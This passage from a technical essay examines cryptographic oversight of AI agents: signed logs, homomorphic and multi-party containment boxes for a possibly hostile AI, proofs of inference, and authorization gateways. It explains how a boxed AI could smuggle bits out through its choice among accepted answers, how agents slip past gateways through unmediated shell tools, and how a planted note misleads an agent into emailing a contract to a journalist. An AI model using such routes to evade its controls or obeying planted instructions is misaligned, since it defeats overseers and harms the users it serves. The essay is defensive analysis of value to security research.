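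A service could also collude with the operator. The owner can sometimes detect this by comparing receipts from different services. If a real transaction would have involved a bank, a shop and a courier, a receipt from the shop alone is suspicious. Figuera describes this cross-checking as an additional defence without a cryptographic guarantee.

The log itself can also withhold entries. An inclusion proof shows that a particular receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every receipt for the agent. If 20 exist and the log returns ten, all ten still verify. This can happen without malice, because the public log that Sello uses as its reference may not support searches by token hash. Sello's first version has no built-in way to prove completeness, but the owner can download and scan the entire log, or services can submit each receipt to several logs, which would all have to withhold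 it to keep it hidden. A log could also sign a statement that its search results are exhaustive, so that a false answer could be traced to it.

Even with these gaps, a single genuine receipt can be good evidence of a violation. If the owner forbade all payments and a bank's receipt shows one, the operator cannot remove that evidence by editing its own records. Finding no such receipt is much weaker evidence that the agent complied with the ban.

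### False entries in a sound ledger

All the theorems about logs treat an entry as a string of bytes, so a ledger preserves a false entry just as it preserves a true one. The harness's false entry from the earlier example, "sent to the client's lawyer", can have an inclusion proof and the signatures of all ten witnesses on the log's root without anyone cheating in any of the four ways Dowling and colleagues define.

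Log designers have long accepted this. Crosby and Wallach write that "a malicious client could insert garbage" and promise only that nobody can later hide or alter a correctly inserted event unnoticed. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* makes the same point about witnesses, which cannot tell whether an entry in a log of device firmware is legitimate firmware. Checking that requires people or programs with specialist knowledge of the log's subject.

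Certificate logs can expose fraud because website owners know which certificates they requested and can recognize a fraudulent one once it is public. Treitz's results depend on this, since they assume a monitor who knows the true keys. Agent logs often lack such a reader. The owner wants a log because they were not present when the agent acted, so they cannot check from their own knowledge an entry saying that the contract went to the lawyer.

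Brömme recommends controls at the point of capture, such as signing each event at its source, keeping keys in hardware and separating the people who run the agent from those who run the recorder. These controls reduce the number of parties who can introduce a false entry. They do not help when an authorized recorder logs the wrong information, such as the recipient the agent requested instead of the address to which the mail software delivered the message.

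A permanent false entry still has some use. The harness recorded "the client's lawyer" as the recipient at a known time, and an append-only log allows corrections only as new entries, so the original remains. If the mail gateway's record names the journalist, the contradiction is evidence against whoever controlled the harness. With an editable log, that person could have changed the entry to match the gateway's record.

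Such a comparison requires a second account of the same fact. A gateway or a receiving service can provide one for an email's recipient, but there is no independent source for the reason the agent gave for choosing that recipient, or for what an employee understood when approving the message.

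## Proofs about hidden and verified computation: encrypted boxes and proofs of execution

Logs describe what a system did, but cryptography can also protect the computation itself, in two ways. Encrypted computation hides a program from the machines that run it, so some people have proposed using it to contain a dangerous AI. Proofs of execution can convince outsiders that a particular model produced a particular output, but they hide nothing from the machine's owner.

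### Christiano's encrypted box

An AI on a computer without a network connection still affects the world a little, because computation gives off heat and radio waves. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) thought it was hard to say what a superintelligence could do with these emissions, so he proposed running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), together with whatever data about the world it needs.

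His argument compares Hal with a harmless program of the same length. Someone encrypts both with the same public key, and the reasoning then goes as follows:

1. If the encryption is secure, nobody without the private key can efficiently tell which ciphertext contains Hal.
2. The computer performs the same operations on either ciphertext, because it cannot read the values and so cannot act on them.
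3. Suppose that running Hal nevertheless had an effect that running the harmless program did not, such as a distinctive pattern of heat or a power cut.
4. Anyone could then identify Hal's ciphertext by running both and watching for the effect.
5. This contradicts the first step, so Hal has no effect that anyone could efficiently detect.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to list the channels Hal might use. It covers heat, radio and channels nobody has thought of, since using any of them would amount to breaking the encryption.

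This holds only if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve and the private key is far away. Nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard, and researchers have recently broken some other hardness assumptions. The key's distance matters because the observer in step 4 doesn't have it. If the key is on a computer in the next room, Hal's surroundings include a machine that can decrypt Hal, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Christiano raises this danger himself, noting that computations that use the key leak some radiation. He suggests that the especially paranoid could do them on a quantum computer.

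### The check inside the box

A box from which nothing ever emerges is of little use, so Christiano adds a procedure for release:

1. Hal runs under encryption for a limited time and may write the code of one new AI to an encrypted output.
2. The operators delete Hal.
3. A test of friendliness runs on the new code, still under encryption, and the operators decrypt only its one-bit result.
4. If the code fails, they decrypt nothing else.
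5. If it passes, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only what it outputs.

Encryption ensures that Hal can get out only by passing the test in step 3, but it doesn't help the test recognise a safe system. The test must do that on its own, even for code that a possibly hostile superintelligence wrote in order to pass. Christiano assumes that such a test exists and admits that certifying friendliness is probably incredibly difficult. There are also mathematical limits on deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe.

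Commenters on the post soon discussed this assumption. One argued that the proof techniques he had in mind would preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers while an AI modifies itself, but would not work on a finished AI from a hostile designer. Someone replied that Hal could be made to supply the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but conceded that somebody would still have to define friendliness in a formal language, which might be as hard as the original problem. Someone else replied that the weak point of the scheme was the friendliness test rather than the quarantine. That seems right to me as a matter of logic, because no such test exists, whereas the quarantine has a proof.

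Christiano also describes a more modest use, asking Hal for an answer that a simple program can verify. If Hal is asked for the two primes whose product is a certain number, there is only one right answer, and Hal can choose only whether to give it. If the test would accept any of 1,024 answers, Hal's choice among them can carry a ten-bit message. A request for working software has so many acceptable answers that Hal could hide a great deal of information in one of them. Any output that somebody decrypts lets Hal send information to the outside world, and the more answers the test accepts, the more Hal can send.

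Most of an agent's work involves acting outside the encrypted box. To email contract.pdf, for example, an encrypted agent needs the harness to decrypt its request and carry it out, and the email can then do as much harm as one sent by an unencrypted agent. The box could contain a rule that allows emails only to the lawyer's address, but an ordinary checkpoint can apply the same rule to an unencrypted agent with a tiny fraction of the computation. The encryption adds protection only against leaks through the hardware.

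Christiano seems to have lost interest in the idea. Under a later forum post, *ai safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, a commenter who describes the 2010 proposal as his own writes that it predates his serious work on AI safety. He doubts that hardware leaks will be an important part of the problem. He expects companies to deploy AI systems broadly, with many chances to cause trouble, well before an AI used in such a limited way could transform anything.

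### Three computers instead of one private key

Terrisse wanted a box that does not depend on unproved mathematics. The three-party scheme mentioned earlier, which he explains in a 2026 LessWrong post, therefore replaces FHE with secure multi-party computation (MPC). The owner splits the dangerous program into three sets of shares and sends one set to each of three computers. The computers jointly run the program without any of them learning what it is, then return their shares of the result, which the owner combines.

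This example uses arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7, so 5 + 4 = 2. To share the secret 3, the owner picks a random slope, say 2, and draws the line f(x) = 3 + 2x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. Computer 1 receives f(1) = 5, computer 2 receives f(2) = 7 = 0, and computer 3 receives f(3) = 9 = 2.

Computer 1's share reveals only that the line has height 5 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 5; if it were 1, the slope would be 4; and so on for all seven possible secrets. Since the owner chose the slope at random, each secret is exactly as likely as it was before the computer received its share. More computing power would not help, because the share contains no information about the secret.

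Two computers together can recover it. The heights 5 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2 give a slope of 0 − 5 = −5, which equals 2 modulo 7, so the height at x = 0 is 5 − 2 = 3.

The computers can also calculate with secrets without reconstructing them. Suppose a second secret, 2, is shared using the line g(x) = 2 + x.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Hidden value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
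| First secret | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Second secret | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Sum of the shares | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Product of the shares | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

To add the numbers, each computer adds its two shares, and the sums lie on a new line that hides 3 + 2 = 5. If each computer multiplies its shares instead, the products hide 3 × 2 = 6, but they lie on a parabola, so recovering the value takes three shares instead of two, and more than three after another multiplication.

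The computers therefore have to turn the parabola back into a line. They first generate shares of a random number r, say 4, that none of them knows. They add r to the product and reveal only the total, 6 + 4 = 3, which gives away nothing about the product because r is random. If their shares of r on a line are 5, 6 and 0, each computer subtracts its share from 3 and gets 5, 4 and 3. These lie on the line 6 − x, which hides the product 6 again. Addition and multiplication are enough to build any circuit, so the three computers can run any program for a fixed number of steps.

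This removes the computational assumptions. A breakthrough in lattice mathematics could let someone open Christiano's box, but it would not help anyone who holds only one share. The guarantee also gives some protection against ordinary software bugs. The numbers that reach any one computer are equally random whatever the hidden program is, so Hal cannot craft an input that exploits a flaw in computer 2.

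Terrisse must instead assume that no two of the three computers pool their shares, that all three follow the protocol, and that each pair has a private channel on which nobody else can listen or impersonate the sender. More elaborate versions of the protocol tolerate computers that cheat, but all still assume some limit on collusion.

The proof also describes an idealised machine that only receives and sends numbers. Terrisse argues that a computer in the scheme cannot blow up because of the dangerous program, since the explosion would reveal information about the program. This argument works for one computer alone, but not for anything that two computers affect together, such as a shared power supply, because two sets of shares do contain the secret. To address this problem, Terrisse recommends putting the computers at least a kilometre apart. He cites a covert channel that researchers have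 confirmed over 87.5 metres and warns that even isolated computers in metal cages can leak information.

He also ran the protocol on a large pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid simulation that can in principle run any program. Each step took about a second, only three times as long as without the protocol. But all three sets of shares were in one program on one computer, so the demonstration tested the arithmetic but not the isolation. Separate computers would have to exchange messages for each successive layer of multiplications, which would add delay because a signal takes at least 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre. Adding parties makes these exchanges less frequent.

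The owner still combines the shares of the result and reads it, so MPC offers no more protection than FHE against a persuasive letter or a flawed design.

### What encrypted computation costs

The best-known practical objection to these boxes is the amount of computation they require. The LessWrong post against cryptographic boxing estimates that FHE takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as running the same program unencrypted. It cites about nine seconds for multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers, and estimates the running time as O(λ⁴ · 2^L), where λ is the security parameter (typically about 128) and L is the circuit depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another. If that formula were right, each additional step in depth would double the running time, and no hardware could ever be fast enough to compensate.

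*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran an encrypted 128-token prompt through Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. An unencrypted run on one H100 takes at least about 5 milliseconds, the time needed to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory at 3.35 terabytes per second. Encryption therefore makes the run roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times slower, well within the range in the objection.

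Generating text is slower, since the model has to run again for each new token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per output token for the same model on a GPU. Most such systems return to the client after every token, which a box could not allow, because only the client can decrypt the result and choose the next token. The system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) keeps the whole loop on the server, including the choice of each token, which makes it the closest existing system to Christiano's proposal. It takes 544 seconds on an H100 to generate one token from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. That is around half a million times longer than the roughly one millisecond it would take without encryption.

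Even these figures are too optimistic for a box that must hide Hal. You and colleagues' system encrypts the prompt but not the model's weights, because it is designed to protect a customer's data. The indistinguishability argument therefore covers only different prompts to the same model, since the machine's operations visibly depend on the weights. The operators would have to encrypt Hal's weights too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one.

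The nine-second multiplication is a poor guide to how long this kind of work takes. The 128-token run needs about a trillion multiplications, which would take almost 300,000 years at nine seconds each. You et al. use a scheme called CKKS, which does approximate arithmetic and packs thousands of numbers into a single ciphertext, so one operation processes all of them.

The exponential formula is wrong for modern schemes. Every ciphertext contains a little random noise, which multiplication increases. Without correction, the noise roughly squares at each multiplication, so its length in bits doubles with every level of depth, which would give a factor of 2^L. Modern schemes shrink the noise after each multiplication, so the number of levels a ciphertext can support grows roughly in proportion to its size. When the levels run out, a procedure called bootstrapping refreshes the ciphertext, in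 effect by decrypting it under a second layer of encryption, and the computation can continue indefinitely. The total computing time is roughly the number of gates times a fixed time per gate, so doubling the number of layers roughly doubles it.

The formula is supposed to include bootstrapping, but the measurements rule it out. An H100 performs at most 33.5 trillion 32-bit integer operations per second, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ in 94.5 seconds. With λ = 128 and no hidden constant, the formula gives that many operations at a depth of 23, but Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with several multiplications in sequence. In measurements by You and colleagues, one bootstrap took between 11.5 and 33.5 milliseconds, depending on the hardware. Kanpak and Unat can calculate in advance how much bootstrapping each token will need from the length of the text.

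FHE therefore multiplies computing time by a very large factor rather than increasing it exponentially, and engineers can reduce that factor. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) reports that its system, Themis, is 4.5 times as fast as an earlier method, THOR. For a 128-token Llama input on one H100, THOR needs 1,652 seconds and Themis about 366. The 94.5-second result from You et al. came two months later.

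Special chips might reduce the overhead further, to between 10 and 100 times under the objection's very optimistic assumptions. Engineers have designed such chips for the basic operations of FHE, but You and colleagues use ordinary GPUs, which need no custom manufacturing. To reach an overhead of 100 on the Llama task, a chip would have to be about 200 times as fast as an H100. Using more chips shortens the wait, but eight H100s use more than twice as much total chip time as one.

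So the objection's practical conclusion holds even though its formula fails. If training a model costs $100 million, a 10,000-fold overhead would make it cost a trillion dollars. The commenter who speaks of the 2010 proposal as their own thought that even a tenfold overhead would be hard to accept.

MPC is faster, although there is less evidence for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol that uses an MPC method called SIGMA. One pass through Llama-2-7B was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof of the same pass. SIGMA is not Terrisse's protocol, and the experiment was not designed to contain the model, but the result suggests that an MPC box for a model of this size would need a lot of computing resources, though not a prohibitive amount.

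### Who holds the keys

Even if encryption added no computational overhead and the friendliness test worked, whoever held the private key and ran the test would decide whether and when to release a superintelligence. The post against cryptographic boxing argues that so much power in one organisation could be about as dangerous as a misaligned AI, even if the people in charge mean well.

The same post suggests dividing the key as a partial reply. In threshold cryptography, n parties each hold a share of the key, and any m of them can decrypt together. In the earlier example, any two of the three shares were enough to recover the secret 3. The parties might be representatives of different countries, and they could also use MPC to run the AI and the test jointly, so that none of them sees the whole computation. The post estimates that this would multiply the computation FHE requires by another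 factor of 100 or more.

Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. If decryption requires five of seven shares, any three parties can block a release and any five can carry one out. Those five can also decrypt an AI that failed the test or was never tested, because the key decrypts anything encrypted with it, and only the parties' agreement ties its use to the test. Dividing the key protects much better against one reckless government or company than against a shared mistake or a hasty majority.

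### Proofs that a model produced an output

Zero-knowledge proofs address a more ordinary problem, which is that someone who uses an AI model over the internet has to trust the provider about where the text came from. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, notes that a provider may secretly run a smaller model to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also lists routing services that substitute another model and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user. The adversary here is the operator, and the model itself may be harmless.

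Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a recent system in detail. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short value computed from a Merkle tree over them.
2. The client sends a prompt and a random number, which fixes the random choices the model makes when it selects words.
3. The server runs the model and returns the reply.
4. The server then computes a proof that the committed weights, this prompt and these random choices give exactly this reply.
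5. The client or an auditor checks the proof against the commitment, without needing the weights.

The statement also includes the rule for when the model stops generating. Otherwise, a server could cut an answer short and still have a valid proof, since the beginning of a correct reply is also correctly computed. The client must also see the complete input. If the server adds a hidden instruction before the prompt, its proof is for a different input and the client rejects it.

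The sumcheck protocol is the main tool for checking billions of multiplications without repeating them. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a huge sum. In a small example, g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, with all arithmetic modulo 101, and the prover claims that the four values of g with x and y each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11.

The prover first sends the sum over y alone, which is the line s(x) = 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 9 = 11, then picks a random x, say 5, for which s(5) = 37. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37, and sends the line t(y) = g(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 11 + 26 = 37, then picks a random y, say 4, for which t(4) = 71. The verifier computes g(5, 4) = 1 + 10 + 60 = 71 directly, which matches t(4).

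A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false first line. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so they differ at a random x with a probability of at least 100 in 101, and the prover would then need similar luck in the second round. With four values, this saves no work. But each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, and real systems choose their random numbers from a range so large that a false claim is very unlikely to pass. Solberg puts the chance of error at 2⁻¹⁰³, and derives the random numbers by hashing the proof so far, so the verifier doesn't have to exchange messages with the prover.

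The arithmetic causes two difficulties. First, numbers that reach the modulus wrap around. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, and a dishonest server could exploit such equalities, which are false in ordinary arithmetic, to alter the computation. Solberg therefore proves limits on the size of every intermediate number so that none can wrap around. Second, ordinary AI servers use floating-point numbers, and rounding makes their results change slightly with the order of the additions and even with how many other requests the servers process at the same time. These small differences can change one word of the output, which then changes everything after it.

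Solberg solves this by replacing the model with a version that uses only integers. Its most likely next word matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scores 81.8 percent, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. A provider who wants valid proofs has to serve this slightly worse version to customers.

### Proving times and model sizes

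Proofs of inference have become much faster, and systems from 2026 handle models that people use. The table includes zkLLM, an earlier system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured for comparison. It also includes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 and that Solberg describes.

| System | Model | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
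|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion) | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in batches of 24 windows | Yes |

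A proof in Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. That is hundreds of times less than the overhead of FHE, because the server runs the model unencrypted, as usual, and only the proof is extra.

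The systems prove different things, so the times are not strictly comparable. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as complete. FlashProve is stronger in other respects. The soundness of its protocol has been proved in the proof-checking language Lean, although the programs that implement it have only been tested. Its proofs are also smaller, at about 19 megabytes, compared with 135 for Sable's 4,096-token proof.

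Each of Sable's proofs also reveals some of the model's encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that a client with about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct all of them. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public and auditors who can spend 19 seconds of processor time on each check.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the integer version by proving that each operation of an ordinary server stayed within set rounding limits, rather than that it gave one exact result. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, took 450 seconds of GPU time, and part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing remains open. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation piece by piece, with a proof of under 4 kilobytes for each piece, but its tests also used small dimensions.

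*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that takes far less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The server commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then opens only a sample of them for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4. As with spot checks on logs, a sample can easily miss a single small change.

Researchers are extending the same methods to training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Each proof covers a challenge of 512 tokens, whereas a full training run processes trillions.

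### Valid proofs of harmful outputs

A proof of inference establishes that certain weights turned a certain input into a certain output. If the agent in the earlier example writes a request to email contract.pdf to a journalist, the server can prove that the model wrote it, and the proof will be as valid as one for a request with the correct address. The statement being proved describes the reply only as a list of numbers, so it doesn't cover what the words mean or what happens when a harness acts on them.

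The commitment has the same limitation. It ties the provider to one set of weights, but those weights can contain a hidden backdoor, and every reply can still carry a valid proof. If evaluators publish the commitment alongside their test results, a client can later verify that replies come from the model they tested. The evidence of safety then comes from the tests, and the proof shows that it applies to the deployed model, which also has any flaws the evaluators missed.

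Proofs also cover only the runs that somebody chose to prove. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A regulator would want to know that a company had no undeclared runs, which valid proofs of the declared runs cannot show. Zhao found the same gap in signed logs. Closing it requires independent evidence about the hardware, such as the number of chips and how they were used.

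A provider could also prove that a second model, trained to detect harmful text, examined each reply and approved it. This would stop an operator from secretly switching the filter off to save money. But as with Christiano's box, safety would depend on how well the filter recognises harm, because the provider could also produce a valid proof of approval for a harmful reply that the filter missed.

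## Proofs about enforcement: which rules a checkpoint can impose on an agent

Cryptography can stop a harness from carrying out a model's harmful request if the action needs a valid signature or token to take effect, but a proof that the model wrote the request does not stop it. When a signature or token is required, an agent without the key cannot exceed the authority that a keyholder has granted. The safety this gives depends on how well people can express what they want as a grant of authority.

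### Keys, tokens and refusals

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway between an agent and its tools, which runs on a separate machine. Each user shares a secret key with the gateway. The agent has none of these keys and can neither read nor change the gateway's rules. If a user asks the agent to email contract.pdf, the request goes through these steps:

1. The user's software computes an HMAC over the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number. An HMAC is a keyed hash, which only someone with the secret key can produce.
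2. The gateway recomputes the HMAC. It rejects the message if the values differ, if the time is more than 300 seconds off, or if the random number has appeared before.
3. The gateway records this as the latest valid message in the session.
4. When the model asks for a tool, the harness sends the request to the gateway with the identifier of that message.
5. The gateway looks up the user's role. It checks whether that role may use the tool, whether the rules allow the recipient, file path or web address, and whether the user has exceeded a rate limit. By default, it refuses any tool that the rules do not mention.
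6. An optional component, the credential broker, adds the mail service's password to an approved request and forwards it.

The gateway has the same key as the user, so it could forge the user's messages. The gateway's operator can therefore accept the HMAC as proof of who sent a message, but an outside judge who distrusts the operator cannot. Kodathala accepts this in return for speed, and each decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds.

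South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, have the service that receives the request do the checking. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent presents three tokens. An ID token from the login provider identifies the person, and an agent token identifies the agent and can list its limitations. The person signs the third, a delegation token, to authorise this agent to act for them. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, so a service can tell if someone has paired it with a different agent. It should also include an expiry time or a place to check for revocation, and it can limit what the agent may do.

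A bank can refuse a payment however the agent tries to make it, whether through a tool, a browser or a script, but only if the bank requires these tokens.

Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, which could let permissions widen as they are passed along. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that cryptographically prevent an agent from passing on a wider permission than it received, while still letting it pass on a narrower one.

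### The guarantee and the routes around it

A checkpoint of this kind guarantees that no action outside the granted authority passes through it. The guarantee holds only if forging an HMAC or signature is infeasible, the keys are secret, and nobody has tampered with the checkpoint or its rules. It covers all of the agent's behaviour only if every way the agent can cause an effect goes through the checkpoint, which security engineers call complete mediation.

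Complete mediation is easy to get wrong. When Kodathala connected the gateway to two existing agent systems and left their built-in shell, file and web tools enabled, the model performed the sensitive action with those tools, bypassing the gateway. By default, the gateway also only returns a verdict, which the harness has to enforce, so a compromised harness could let a refused action run.

Kodathala offers three remedies. A program can scan the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, or the operator can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The third and strongest is the credential broker, because an agent that bypasses the gateway still has no passwords to use.

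Kodathala also tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios from a published collection of agent failures. The models that completed all eight refused between 38 and 100 percent of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this result follows almost automatically from the set-up, which identified the caller as someone other than the owner and denied such callers the tools that the attacks needed. The test still shows that the outcome no longer depended on which model was running.

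In a more informative comparison on nine documented cases, the full gateway blocked all of them, while a version that checked only the details of each call, without the sender's identity, blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs. A rule about the tool alone must either allow the attacker's calls or block the owner's. Kodathala both built the gateway and designed these tests, so an independent evaluation might find more failures.

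### A misled agent with valid credentials

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a user asks an agent to send contract.pdf to the client's lawyer, and an attacker has put a note in the same folder that gives a journalist's address as the lawyer's new one. The agent treats the note as true and calls the mail tool to send the file to that address.

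The user's message is genuine and recent, and its HMAC is valid. The HMAC covers the user's words but not the address that the agent chose afterwards, so the cryptographic check passes. The agent is using the user's real authority for the attacker's purpose, without having stolen or forged anything.

Kodathala says that checking identity works against an attacker who is a different person from the user, but does not constrain an injection that acts under the user's own authority. Only the rules about recipients, paths and amounts can help against such an injection. In a test on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, the gateway blocked all seven calls that the models directed towards the attacker. It did so using a list of known payees, and any other checkpoint with the same list would have blocked the same calls. The list also blocked a legitimate first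 payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 percent. Both models resisted the attacks well enough that none succeeded even without the gateway, so the gateway did not reduce the number of successful attacks on this benchmark.

A list of permitted addresses would also stop the email to the journalist. South and colleagues recommend basing control of agents on limits like this, which cover resources such as files, databases and addresses, because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. Limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", are closer to how people think but harder to define. If a token permits the agent to "send the contract to the client's lawyer", the system has to work out who the lawyer is, and a model that reads the planted note may get this wrong again.

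To make resource limits easier to write, South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate a person's instructions into formal permissions, which the person then reviews. If the person misses a mistake, the checkpoint will enforce the incorrect permissions.

Asking a person to approve each action is another option, but it adds limited protection. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant permissions without reading them. Das remarks that someone who approves 93 percent of permission prompts is not really authorising individual actions. Das ties each approval to one exact action, so nobody can swap the address afterwards, but a careless approval of the journalist's address is still valid.

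### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*aiAuthZ* checks each tool call separately, except when it applies rate limits. More elaborate checkpoints can also take the agent's earlier actions into account. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits of what such mechanisms can achieve. It covers every mechanism that monitors a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. The monitor's decisions can depend on the whole run so far, but not on the program's future steps or on what the program would have done in other circumstances.

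Write σ for a run, meaning a sequence of steps, and p(σ) for the statement that σ obeys the rule. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold:

- The rule judges runs one at a time. A system obeys it exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ that the system could produce.
- Nothing can repair a violation. If p(τ) is false for a partial run τ, it is also false for every continuation of τ.
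- Every violation happens at some finite point. If p(σ) is false, then for some number i, p is already false for the first i steps of σ.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties, which means only that a certain identifiable bad thing never happens. An agent that obeys them isn't necessarily safe, because it can still do harm that nobody thought to write a rule against.

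Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. After that, it stops the program at any attempt to send a message. The following table applies the conditions to an office agent.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
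|---|---|---|
| No email goes to an address outside the list | Yes | The request itself breaks the rule |
| No external email follows the reading of a client file | Yes | The monitor can remember whether the agent has read one |
| The agent eventually answers every client | No | At every point, an answer could still come later |
| The agent answers every client within an hour | No | The monitor can stop the agent but not the clock |
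| The agent's emails reveal nothing about the contract | No | This depends on what the agent would have written if the contract had been different |
| No client loses money because of an email | No | The loss happens later and outside the agent's steps |

Some of these limits hold only if the monitor can do nothing except stop the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can also suppress an action without ending the run, or insert actions, and finds that they can enforce more rules. A monitor that can insert actions could meet the one-hour deadline by sending the client an acknowledgement just before the hour is up, if an acknowledgement counts as an answer.

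The rule about revealing nothing is harder to enforce, because a single run doesn't contain enough information to show whether an agent broke it. Suppose agents A and B each read a contract and then email a contact to suggest a time for a call. Agent A always suggests three o'clock. Agent B suggests three if the contract is worth more than a million dollars and four if it isn't, so a contact who knows this learns something about the price. When the contract is worth more than a million, the monitor sees both agents read it and send the same email. Only agent B leaks, because it would have sent a different email if the contract had been worth less. Zhao's impossibility proof for logs relies on the same kind of indistinguishable pair.

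A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks. For example, if the agent is forbidden to send anything after reading the contract, it can't reveal anything about the contract by email. Schneider points out that a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable runs. In the extreme case, a monitor can always enforce a rule that forbids every run, but such a rule is useless.

Even an enforceable rule has to cover the right steps. To enforce the rule about files and messages, somebody must identify every way the program can send a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For an agent with a shell and a browser, that list is long, and it can grow whenever someone installs a new tool.

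### Four permitted steps that leak a price

For example, a firm might let its agent read client files, write and read its own notes, and email a weekly newsletter to subscribers, but forbid it to email any file from the client folder to anyone except that client's lawyer. The checkpoint checks each call separately.

| Step | What the agent does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads contract.pdf on Monday to answer a question from a colleague | Allowed, because it may read client files |
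| 2 | Writes "Deal agreed at $4.2 million" in its notes | Allowed, because it may write notes |
| 3 | Reads its notes on Friday to prepare the newsletter | Allowed, because it may read notes |
| 4 | Emails subscribers a newsletter that mentions the deal and its price | Allowed, because the newsletter is not a client file |

The journalist subscribes to the newsletter and now knows the price. The checkpoint worked as intended, every credential was valid, and there was no attack. Kodathala lists harmful sequences of permitted calls as one limit of *aiAuthZ* and notes that other systems that authorise actions in advance share it.

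A monitor with a memory could stop step 4 by enforcing the rule that an agent may not send external email after reading a client file. The monitor would have to keep its record from Monday to Friday and apply the rule to any other agent that used the notes. But the rule would also stop an agent from reading contract.pdf and sending it to the lawyer, which was the original task. The firm can make an exception for the lawyer, but the rule would still block the newsletter in any week when the agent had opened a client file, even if the newsletter contained nothing about clients.

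Another approach tracks the data instead of the agent. The firm labels contract.pdf as confidential, and everything derived from it gets the same label and cannot leave. This works well in ordinary programs, where an analyst can trace which values affect which others. In a language model, any input word can influence every word the model writes after it, so a cautious tracker has to label everything the model writes after reading the contract. Most of the notes are soon labeled confidential, and a person or program then has to read them and decide which are harmless.

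*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system, Bounded Agents, that uses the session's history, its scope and a set of budgets to reject prohibited combinations of actions. Budgets suit harms that add up, such as many small payments, because the monitor only has to keep a running total. To block a leak, someone has to foresee the combination of actions that would cause it, and few people would expect combining notes and a newsletter to be dangerous.

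### Limits on judging programs and text

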